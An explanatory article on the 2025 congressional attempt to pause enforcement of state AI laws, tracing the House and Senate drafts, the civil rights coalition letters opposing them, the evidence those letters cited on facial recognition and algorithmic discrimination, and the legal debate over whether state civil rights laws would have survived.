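# Civil rights groups' opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

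## What the moratorium would have done

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state and local laws about artificial intelligence. Civil rights organisations wrote to Congress that this would leave people unprotected when software helps decide who gets a job or a home. Supporters replied that companies could not build AI under fifty different sets of rules, and that laws that did not single out AI would stay in force. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July. Its sponsors had rewritten it several times in the seven weeks before that vote, and the consequences for a state that kept enforcing its laws varied considerably between drafts.

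### Preemption, discrimination and the budget process

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a federal rule, but the moratorium contained no federal rule for AI. It would have blocked only enforcement, so states could still have passed AI laws, as Maria Cantwell pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. However, they would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and led the opposition there.

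Some of the laws on Cantwell's list addressed algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of a protected group that results from the use of an automated system. For example, a landlord might use software trained on old eviction records to predict which applicants will miss their rent. The software may give lower scores to applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, including many who would have paid on time, even if it never receives anyone's race as an input. A 2024 Colorado law, then due to take effect in February 2026, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination of this kind. New Hampshire had barred its agencies from using AI to classify people by personal characteristics in ways that result in discrimination.

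H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, not the 60 votes most legislation needs to end a filibuster. It eventually passed the Senate 51–50 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to some other policy aim. The Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on which provisions comply.

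### The House texts

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first version of the moratorium on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP, the news service of a privacy professionals' association. The official print, U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* (2025), preserves the committee's wording, under which no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. The ban applied to states directly, so they could not avoid it by turning down a federal grant.

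Much of the moratorium's breadth came from its definition of an automated decision system. Besides machine learning, the definition included software built on "statistical modeling" or "data analytics" if it produced an output such as a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Statistical modelling is far older than the current AI industry, and on its face the definition covered ordinary credit scores and rankings of job applicants, which are the source of much of the worry about discrimination.

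A paragraph headed "rule of construction" listed what states could still enforce. It protected laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. States could keep substantive requirements on AI, including rules on design, data handling, documentation and civil liability, only if federal law imposed them, or if they came from a generally applicable law and applied "in the same manner" to non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions". A generally applicable law covers conduct regardless of the technology used, such as a ban on race discrimination in housing. The central legal dispute became whether the exception for these laws would have preserved state civil rights statutes.

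The full House passed an amended bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. As passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* applies the moratorium to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that has "entered into interstate commerce". The amended definition of an AI system omits "software" and "application" but keeps "tool" and "utility", which probably cover the same systems. More importantly, the amended text adds an exception for any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to safeguard enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

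The criminal exception would have done little to protect civil rights law, which is enforced mostly through lawsuits and civil penalties. Under the same exception, according to Cantwell's summary, a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but it could not have enforced a law letting the victim sue.

### Why the Senate turned to broadband money

The House version had an obvious weakness under the Byrd rule. It sat in the same section as a $500 million appropriation for new AI systems in the federal government, and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, defended it as protecting that investment. That link to federal spending was weak. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an opponents' memorandum on the Senate Commerce Committee's site, pointed out that state agencies and private citizens enforce state AI laws against private companies, so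 suspending those laws would neither raise nor save federal money. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported that Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and managed the provision in the Senate, had acknowledged that a challenge was possible.

In response, Cruz released a draft on 5 June that tied the moratorium to federal funding. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme has $42.45 billion for extending internet access. The new draft added $500 million to it for AI infrastructure and, as Roll Call (2025) reported, made eligibility depend on whether a state paused its AI rules. The draft kept the ten-year period but dropped the exception for criminal laws, a change that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) noted in its comparison of the two texts.

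The penalty was now financial and potentially large. The Commerce Department could "deobligate" a state's grant if the state broke the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Obligated money is money the government has legally committed to a recipient, whether or not it has paid it out, and deobligating it withdraws that commitment. The department had already obligated the BEAD money to the states, so they could lose funds they were counting on.

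The parliamentarian found on 21 June that Cruz's provision satisfied the Byrd rule, CFO Dive reported. This did not end the drafting.

### The "temporary pause" and the $42 billion question

On 25 June Cruz published a revision that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" but kept its ten-year length. His Senate Commerce Committee described it as an optional $500 million programme and added, in *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, that a participating state's "tech-neutral" laws, such as consumer protection laws, would be unaffected. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that a state could ignore the conditions if it did not want the new money (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*, 2025).

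Opponents read the same text as putting all $42.45 billion at risk. *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the fullest version of their argument. The pause bound any state "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after enactment. "This section" was the entire statute that creates BEAD, so the plain meaning covered the old money as well as the new. A second clause blocked funds for any state or "subgrantee" out of compliance. Subgrantees are the internet providers that do the building, and the states had not yet passed any money on to them.

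Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, worked through what this could mean for Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and a law requiring some businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI:

1. Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause, even if it asked for none of the new $500 million.
2. Until it certified, it could not commit its $317 million to broadband providers.
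3. The Commerce Department could deobligate the $317 million for non-compliance.
4. The department could then offer the money back with the pause attached, or send it to states that had accepted the pause.

The critics seem to have been right about the 25 June wording, because the text did not confine its conditions to the new appropriation, whatever its sponsor intended. Events over the next few days support their reading. According to the think tank, Bloomberg reported on 26 June that the parliamentarian had advised Cruz to rewrite the provision. A new draft appeared on 27 June, and the parliamentarian approved the provision again that day. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the new draft addressed nearly every problem the center had raised, though it still thought one phrase could be read to cover all of BEAD.

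Cruz's side did not deny a narrower risk. A state that took some of the new money and then broke the pause could also lose its existing BEAD grant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The bill reserved $25 million of the $500 million for other purposes, so an even split of the rest among fifty states would have given each less than $10 million. Utah would have risked $317 million to receive roughly that amount.

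Cantwell also argued that states would not have a free choice in practice, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money. The bill's wording could not settle whether he would do this, but her prediction was plausible because the department had already revoked its approval of three states' final plans.

### The five-year compromise

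Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a different objection. She did not want to lose her state's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. Axios (2025) reported that she had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws. The deal they announced on 29 June instead shortened the moratorium from ten years to five, kept the link to the $500 million, and listed several kinds of law that states could still enforce.

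The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* reproduces the clause protecting generally applicable laws. The clause gave as examples laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Civil rights law was not among them, but the list was open-ended, so the omission did not exclude it. The clause also added a new requirement that a protected law address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

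Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, thought this condition would probably defeat the purpose of the deal. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it burdens them disproportionately, more or less by design. They also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing a law, and that courts would have taken years to settle what "undue" meant. R Street, a think tank that backed the pause, disagreed in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that generally applicable laws had always been exempt and the new language only made this clear. Blackburn abandoned the deal before the Senate voted.

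### The case for a moratorium

Supporters wanted a single national market. An AI product usually ships to every state at once, so a developer may have to satisfy the strictest state or maintain different versions. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported about 1,000 bills regulating AI, enacted or pending. Pending bills often die, so this count overstates the rules companies faced, but it shows how quickly the rules could multiply.

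The burden would fall more heavily on start-ups than on large companies, which can spread similar legal costs over many more customers. Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's staff, quotes the American Innovators Network, a start-up group, calling the patchwork of state laws "a complete barrier to entry". The US Chamber of Commerce made the same point about small businesses generally. The argument is plausible, but none of the endorsements estimates the cost. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the House's AI task force, used the argument to answer the charge that the moratorium was a gift to the largest technology companies.

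Supporters constantly cited competition with China. In a Lawfare article quoted by IAPP, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argued that conflicting and costly state rules would slow American developers just as the race was getting closer. Other supporters mainly wanted to give Congress time. A spokesman for Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, said Polis generally supported a moratorium so that Congress could work out a solution for all fifty states. His support was awkward for opponents because he had signed the country's first broad law against algorithmic discrimination only a year earlier. However, he had published reservations when he signed it, and the legislature was already expected to revise it.

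The moratorium's weak point was that it would have suspended state AI rules for up to ten years with no federal standard to replace them and no duty on Congress to write one. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves, but the European Union has an AI law of its own.

The move to broadband money made the argument even harder to make. Lutnick promoted the June text as "a single national standard for AI" that would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", while Cruz was telling senators that any state could decline the money. The Center for American Progress said these claims contradicted each other. It argued that if California could turn down its share of $500 million and keep its rules, companies would still face a patchwork, so the bill could deliver Lutnick's single standard only if states had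 no real choice about the money.

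## What the civil rights letters said and the evidence behind them

Opponents began writing to Congress within a week of the House committee's vote. Between 19 May and 30 June 2025, civil rights groups sent or signed at least eight letters against the moratorium. The most important letter, dated 12 June, cited evidence of discrimination by automated systems, and some of that evidence has held up better than the rest.

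### The first letters to the House

The advocacy group Demand Progress organised the first letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which went to Speaker Mike Johnson, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and other members of Congress on 19 May. It carries 141 names (National Nurses United appears twice), including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of over 240 national groups. Musicians' unions, climate groups and a school superintendents' association also signed. The signatories asked Congress to reject the moratorium, which they called a "total immunity provision".

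One of the groups' arguments did not depend on how broadly courts would read the bill. A regulator who suspects that hiring software discriminates needs to know what data it uses and how it scores people. The groups argued that the moratorium would often make this "virtually impossible" to find out, so officials could not enforce even general laws against discrimination. That is probably too strong, since regulators can demand documents once they open an investigation, but without disclosure rules they may never learn of a reason to open one.

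The groups also wrote that attorneys general in seven named states had shown interest in bringing AI cases under their own laws. The evidence in their footnotes is uneven. Texas had opened investigations into Character.AI and other companies, but in the cited press releases, Alabama's attorney general sought federal action on the Chinese AI platform DeepSeek, and Pennsylvania's sought federal action on AI in marketing calls.

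The next day the coalition's technology arm wrote separately to the House. The Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter Opposing 10-year State AI Moratorium* (2025) went to Gus Bilirakis and Jan Schakowsky, the chair and senior Democrat of the subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, for the record of a hearing on AI regulation. The Center objected that Congress was displacing state laws when it had "enacted no safeguards to speak of", and listed what it wanted from a federal law:

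- assessments of AI systems used in consequential decisions, to ensure that they treat people fairly
- notice to people when AI systems affect them
- a way for people harmed by faulty AI to seek redress
- limits on the personal data companies collect, and security for what they keep
- independent audits to ensure that companies put these measures in place

So the Center wanted national rules, as many of the moratorium's supporters said they did, but it did not want Congress to suspend state rules first. It did not say whether such a federal law should override stricter state ones.

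### The letter of 12 June

After the bill reached the Senate, the Leadership Conference (2025) and its allies wrote to senators on 12 June. The posted letter lists 60 names, including the Leadership Conference. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* reported "more than 50" organisations, and the coalition's headline gave the number as "50+".

Several of the best-known civil rights organisations had not signed the Demand Progress letter but signed this one, including the NAACP, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the National Urban League and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Other Black organisations that signed included Color of Change and the National Action Network. Latino signatories included UnidosUS and the League of United Latin American Citizens, and Asian American signatories included Asian Americans Advancing Justice and the Japanese American Citizens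 League. Two disability organisations also signed, the American Association of People with Disabilities and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, as did three large unions representing communications, service and food workers.

Most of the remaining signers are digital rights groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, consumer groups such as Public Citizen, and specialists in housing, employment or criminal justice. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance and the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, which work on internet access, also signed, although the Senate draft offered states more broadband money.

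The signatories asked senators to strip the moratorium from H.R. 1 "no matter how it appears". They named state laws that they expected to become unenforceable:

- requirements in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that facial recognition systems undergo independent testing or meet accuracy standards
- rules in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico on disclosing the use of AI in political advertisements
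- Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems

They also said the moratorium could obstruct general civil rights laws, which was a more contested claim. They overstated the ban's scope when they wrote that it would reach enforcement "related to any computerized system", because the bill's definition of an automated decision system required an output that materially influenced or replaced a human decision.

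The groups did not think every law they were defending was good. Their footnote on Virginia cites an article whose title says the state's facial recognition bill gives police "too much leeway". They acknowledged that signatories were still arguing over many state bills, and wanted states to be able to continue those arguments.

The June letter reuses much of the Center's text from May but adds an argument about broadband. The Senate would have made states choose between regulating AI and receiving broadband money. The signatories called this a "false choice" because the federal government had already promised states the money. The May letters had opposed the moratorium outright, but in June the groups went further and told senators that it "cannot be saved through edits". This was sensible because Cruz had already rewritten the provision once, and a group that objects only to details invites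 the sponsor to fix them and claim its support.

Some smaller edits look like attempts to appeal to Republican senators. In the sentence "Innovation and equity are not mutually exclusive", "equity" became "fairness", and an example about non-consensual intimate imagery replaced one about manipulating elections. The revised letter also dropped the list of federal safeguards, leaving a general offer to work with Congress.

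### Letters before the vote

On 25 June, the day Cruz published his "temporary pause", Demand Progress sent a second letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer and other senators. Most of the text and nearly all the signatories were the same as in May, but the groups now called the funding condition "budgetary blackmail" and told senators that no version of the moratorium was acceptable.

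Demand Progress argued in *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* that the broadband condition had made the provision worse. But the Senate version, unlike the House text, in principle let states refuse the moratorium, so it was worse only for states that would lose an existing broadband grant by refusing.

In a letter on 28 June, the Leadership Conference (2025) urged senators to reject the whole reconciliation bill, mostly because of its cuts to Medicaid, food assistance and student aid. Only one paragraph of the letter was about the moratorium.

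Two days later the coalition issued three short voting recommendations. The Leadership Conference asked senators to vote no on amendment 2602, the Cruz–Blackburn compromise, arguing that its broad language would still block laws ranging from state civil rights statutes to protections for children against online predators. The Leadership Conference (2025) supported amendment 2763, a proposal by Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to strike the moratorium. *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814* backed another amendment to strike it, whose sponsors also included Blackburn and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Letters of the same date therefore list Blackburn as a sponsor of both the compromise and the amendment to remove the moratorium.

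In its two recommendations to strike the moratorium, the coalition overstated the broadband threat. It told senators that every state with BEAD funds would have to give up its authority over AI or lose billions. This was a fair reading of the 25 June text, but a much weaker one after the redraft two days later.

In all three letters, the Leadership Conference said it would "score" the vote. Its *Voting Record* rates each member of Congress by the percentage of selected votes in which they side with the coalition. The coalition has rated members of every Congress since 1969 and says a rating is neither an endorsement nor a condemnation. A senator who voted for the Cruz–Blackburn amendment would have received a lower rating. That probably put little pressure on most Republicans, who already disagreed with the coalition on much of the bill.

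### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

The most specific evidence in the June letter concerns facial recognition. The signatories wrote that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified were Black. They took the figure from *Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated* (Sanford, 2024), an article for the Innocence Project, which also signed the letter. The first documented case was Robert Williams's, in January 2020. Investigators ran grainy footage of a watch theft through facial recognition software, which matched it to his expired driving licence photo. Detroit police held him for 30 hours.

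Sanford's count was sixteen months old when the groups used it, and the number of known cases has since grown. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 people for the ACLU in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Their list includes six people whom police had arrested before the June letter but Sanford had not named, though some of those cases may not have been public at the time. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put the total at 15 by June 2026. Other organisations count fewer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented arrests as of March 2026.

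Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, but it now includes several white people. One is Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The share who are Black has therefore probably fallen since 2024, although Yu and Wessler do not give a figure.

These counts show that the harm is real, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or whether the software causes the racial difference. Nobody has a reliable total of police searches, or a breakdown by race, to compare them with. Three of the six Black people Sanford named were arrested in Detroit, where most residents are Black, so police errors of any kind there would fall mostly on Black people. The counts are also minimums, because a suspect may never learn that police used the software. According to Yu and Wessler, Maryland police concealed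 its use from the court when they applied for a warrant against Kimberlee Williams.

Police procedure played a large part in these cases. The software looks for similar faces, so when it is wrong it tends to pick an innocent person who resembles the suspect. Police may then put that person's photo in a lineup beside people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks the lookalike. The lineup mostly repeats the software's error, even though it appears to confirm the match independently. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such lineups. Police also ignored obvious discrepancies. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and a man arrested in New York was eight inches taller than the suspect.

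The state laws the signatories named deal with testing and accuracy. More accurate software would prevent some wrongful arrests, but a rule requiring independent evidence would address the lineup problem more directly. Detroit adopted such a rule when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar protection in state law, which the moratorium might have made unenforceable.

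ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a November ruling in the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The federal judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached a verdict. Kentucky was not among the states in the ACLU's June count, so his is probably an additional case.

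In September, McConvey (2026) reported on another lawsuit, which concerns a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after North Dakota police relied on a false facial recognition match (*False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*).

The moratorium applied only to state and local law, so it would not have blocked constitutional claims like Osorio's. But a lawsuit can only compensate someone after the arrest, while state rules on testing and corroboration are meant to prevent it.

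### Error rates by group

The signatories cited a study of the face recognition software itself by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

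A facial recognition algorithm converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

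Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers from one group and one in 10,000 from another, a hundredfold gap. If a system compares a new photo with 100,000 photos of other people from the same group, multiplying the error rate by 100,000 gives the average number of false matches per search. That is one false match in every ten searches for the first group and ten in every search for the second.

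On the high-quality application photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On US mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, but this gap was smaller than the racial one. The signatories' footnote accurately reported higher rates for Black and East Asian people than for white people. It did not mention the exceptions, which were that some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces and some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

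A larger difficulty in using the study to explain wrongful arrests is that police investigators may set the threshold to zero, so that the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever the culprit's race. Grother and colleagues call differences in the algorithm's false positive rate "immaterial" in this situation because the outcome depends on how well a human reviewer judges the candidates, which they did not test.

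The NIST results apply more directly to systems that raise an alarm automatically. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters. Staff acting on false matches confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists notes that federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and that they banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. This case would have illustrated the NIST findings better than the arrests did, but the signatories did not mention it.

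NIST has continued testing, and some algorithms still have large gaps between demographic groups. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with about 858,000 photos against a database of about 350,000 people. In one example, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In a third, apparently from a different algorithm, no group of women had a rate more than three times that of Eastern European women.

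The make-up of the database affects these figures, because a larger group offers more chances for a false match, and NIST warns against applying them to other databases. But the make-up cannot explain most of the gap. The database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, far short of 200 times. West African women had a higher error rate than Eastern European women, even though the database held fewer than half as many West African women. A more serious limitation is that NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so these tests do not directly measure error rates for Black Americans.

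According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives arise mainly because two faces look alike, and they occur even with excellent photos. False positive rates can differ between groups when a group is under-represented in the images used to train an algorithm. Developers can therefore reduce these gaps, and buyers who see test results can choose an algorithm with smaller ones. The state testing laws thus have a clear purpose, even if they would not have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests.

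### Renters and disability benefits

The Leadership Conference and its allies gave much less detail about their other two examples. They cited a 2024 TechEquity report for the claim that automated systems had unfairly recommended that landlords exclude qualified Black and Latino renters, and a 2022 Tech Policy Press article for the claim that such systems had cut people with disabilities off from public benefits. Each example took up part of one sentence and included no numbers, so senators could not tell from the letter how many people the systems had affected or how anyone had established that the decisions were wrong.

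In the housing example, a higher rejection rate for Black renters is a reason to examine the software, but it could partly reflect differences in income or credit history. Showing that the software rejected qualified renters requires further evidence, such as evidence that they would have paid their rent as reliably as the people it accepted.

Disability programmes serve disabled people, so any faulty formula for calculating benefits will harm them, even if it treats them no worse than anyone else. The benefits example therefore involves a serious harm, the loss of care or income, but not necessarily discrimination. Where a state agency runs the programme, the state can stop using the software without enforcing a law against anyone. It has no direct control over a private landlord's screening software, so the moratorium would probably have made more difference to renters than to people receiving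 benefits.

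## Whether the moratorium would have blocked state civil rights law

The moratorium would clearly have blocked state laws written specifically for automated decisions. Its effect on general civil rights laws, which ban discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision, was less clear. The 12 June letter warned that the moratorium could obstruct those laws too, and the moratorium's supporters replied that it exempted them. General civil rights laws would probably have remained enforceable in most cases, but defendants would have gained new arguments for delaying or defeating a lawsuit.

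### Laws written for automated decisions

Colorado's AI Act covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. Under the act, a company that carried out specified duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A business using such a system had to assess the system's effects, tell people about it, explain any decision that went against them, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Colorado has since replaced the act with narrower notice and disclosure duties, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

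New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool, but may keep using the tool even if it did badly in the audit.

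Neither law places the same duties on a manager who reads applications by hand, so neither fits the exception for generally applicable laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, an analysis for IAPP, thought the moratorium seemed to target laws like Colorado's. The law firm Orrick, in *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025), said Texas's new AI law was also at risk. The ban also covered "political subdivisions", so a city law would have been no safer than a state one.

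State rules on police facial recognition were also at risk because they single out one kind of AI. Cantwell argued that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing rules on how their own agencies buy and use commercial AI, though they could still have governed AI they developed themselves. Zweifel-Keegan found the effect on states' internal rules less clear. A governor could presumably still have ordered the state police not to use a product, but making a city's police department follow a state testing law would have looked much more like enforcement.

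### The argument that general laws were at risk too

David Brody, who founded the Digital Justice Initiative at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, argued that almost no state civil law was safe. Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, went through the House text phrase by phrase:

1. A state "enforces" a law whenever its courts apply it, even in a lawsuit between two private parties.
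2. A law can be one "regulating" AI without mentioning AI, because applying any law to a system regulates that system.
3. The definition of an automated decision system takes in "any meaningful use of a computer", since nearly all software analyses data and produces an output that someone may rely on.
4. The word "and" joins the exceptions for civil laws, so a law must meet every condition. Its main purpose must be to help AI spread, it must place no special requirements on AI, and any fee it charges must be reasonable. Almost no law does all of this.
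5. Even without the "and" problem, a general law survives only if it treats AI in the same way as non-AI systems with "comparable functions". Some software has no non-computer equivalent.

The first step is plausible. Brody supported it with *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case about when the Constitution limits state courts, but Congress may have meant something narrower by "enforce". Still, the bill's exceptions mention "civil liability", which suggests that its drafters expected the ban to reach lawsuits. The second step is convincing, because the bill would not have needed an exception for general laws if they never counted as regulating AI.

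Brody's third step overstates the definition's breadth, much as the 12 June letter did. The definition would not cover one of his examples, a school rule against smartphones in classrooms. But this matters little for discrimination, because the definition covers tenant scores and rankings of job applicants on any reading.

The House-passed text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) confirms that Brody was right about the word "and". But on his reading the exception for general laws would have had almost no effect, because general laws do not exist to promote AI. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a clause without effect. Reading "and" as "or" would not have worked either, as Brody pointed out, because it would have exempted any law that charged no fee, including most of the AI laws the bill was meant to stop.

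A court could have avoided this by treating laws that promote AI and general laws as two separate exceptions, with the limit on fees applying to both. The drafters probably intended that, but they didn't write it that way, and some judges would have applied the text as written.

The "comparable functions" test was a more lasting problem. Brody accepted that a ban on race discrimination by shops might pass it, because the ban applies equally to physical and online stores. Fair housing law looks similar, since landlords chose tenants long before they had software. But the bill compared AI with other "models and systems", and a landlord's lawyer could have argued that a manager's personal judgement is not a model or a system.

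Some newer forms of discrimination would have been harder still to fit within the moratorium's exception. Brody mentions a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that accuses Meta of illegally steering higher education advertisements by race on Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers could choose which neighbourhoods received a paper leaflet, but no paper system selects advertisements for each reader based on their recorded behaviour. Meta could reasonably have argued that nothing comparable existed.

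### The supporters' reading

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who had argued for a moratorium in Lawfare, read the same text much more narrowly. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), they wrote that the moratorium targeted laws that single out AI, and that general laws would survive if they applied equally to comparable non-AI systems. They listed civil rights law among the protections that would remain. They also quoted a 2024 letter from the Massachusetts attorney general advising that existing anti-discrimination laws apply to AI as they would in any other setting.

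Where the text was unclear, Frazier and Thierer expected courts to apply the presumption against preemption, under which a federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. Protecting residents from discrimination is one such power.

Their reading gives the exception for general laws a real purpose, and Zweifel-Keegan, who was not campaigning for the bill, also thought technology-neutral civil rights laws might escape the ban. But the ban was not limited to laws that "specifically" target AI. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that "regulating" was undefined and that its reach over general laws would be "a key question". They also presented the exceptions as alternatives without addressing the word "and".

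The presumption might not have applied to the moratorium. Frazier and Thierer noted that lawyers debate whether it applies when Congress expressly preempts state law, as the moratorium would have done. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to apply it in such a case and looked only at the statute's plain wording. Brody's argument was strongest on the plain wording of the moratorium.

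Frazier and Thierer also suggested that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending should strengthen its general anti-discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of passing a law about AI. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name, so a state that followed this advice would have passed a law clearly at risk of being blocked.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, was more cautious in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states’ AI regulations* (2025). Kak thought it reasonable to read the exceptions as saving California's privacy law but risky to count on courts agreeing. The same seems true of civil rights law. Brody predicted five to ten years of litigation over the scope of the moratorium, which would have lasted ten years, so even a plaintiff who was right about the law could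 have spent most of that time proving it.

### How the Senate changed the exception

Cruz's draft of 5 June removed one of Brody's main objections. General laws no longer had to pass the "comparable functions" test, which now applied only to fees. The draft, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), allowed requirements that came from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" (law that judges develop case by case, such as the rules on negligence).

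The word "and" was still there, so Brody's literal argument was still possible. But the exception was now simpler and harder to interpret as having no effect. Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the provision, described the exception as permitting requirements that already existed under generally applicable state law.

The Cruz–Blackburn compromise of 29 June improved the structure of the exceptions but made the test more complicated. Arnold and Bullock thought its rearranged paragraphs were probably meant to apply the limit on fees to both general laws and laws that promote AI. This implies that the two were separate exceptions, which would largely have solved the problem caused by the word "and".

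However, a general law now had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock argued that this condition was not limited to common law, the last item in the clause's list of examples, because a comma separated the condition from the list and because common law is the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately. They expected the condition to endanger some general laws that the earlier draft had spared, such as data protection laws.

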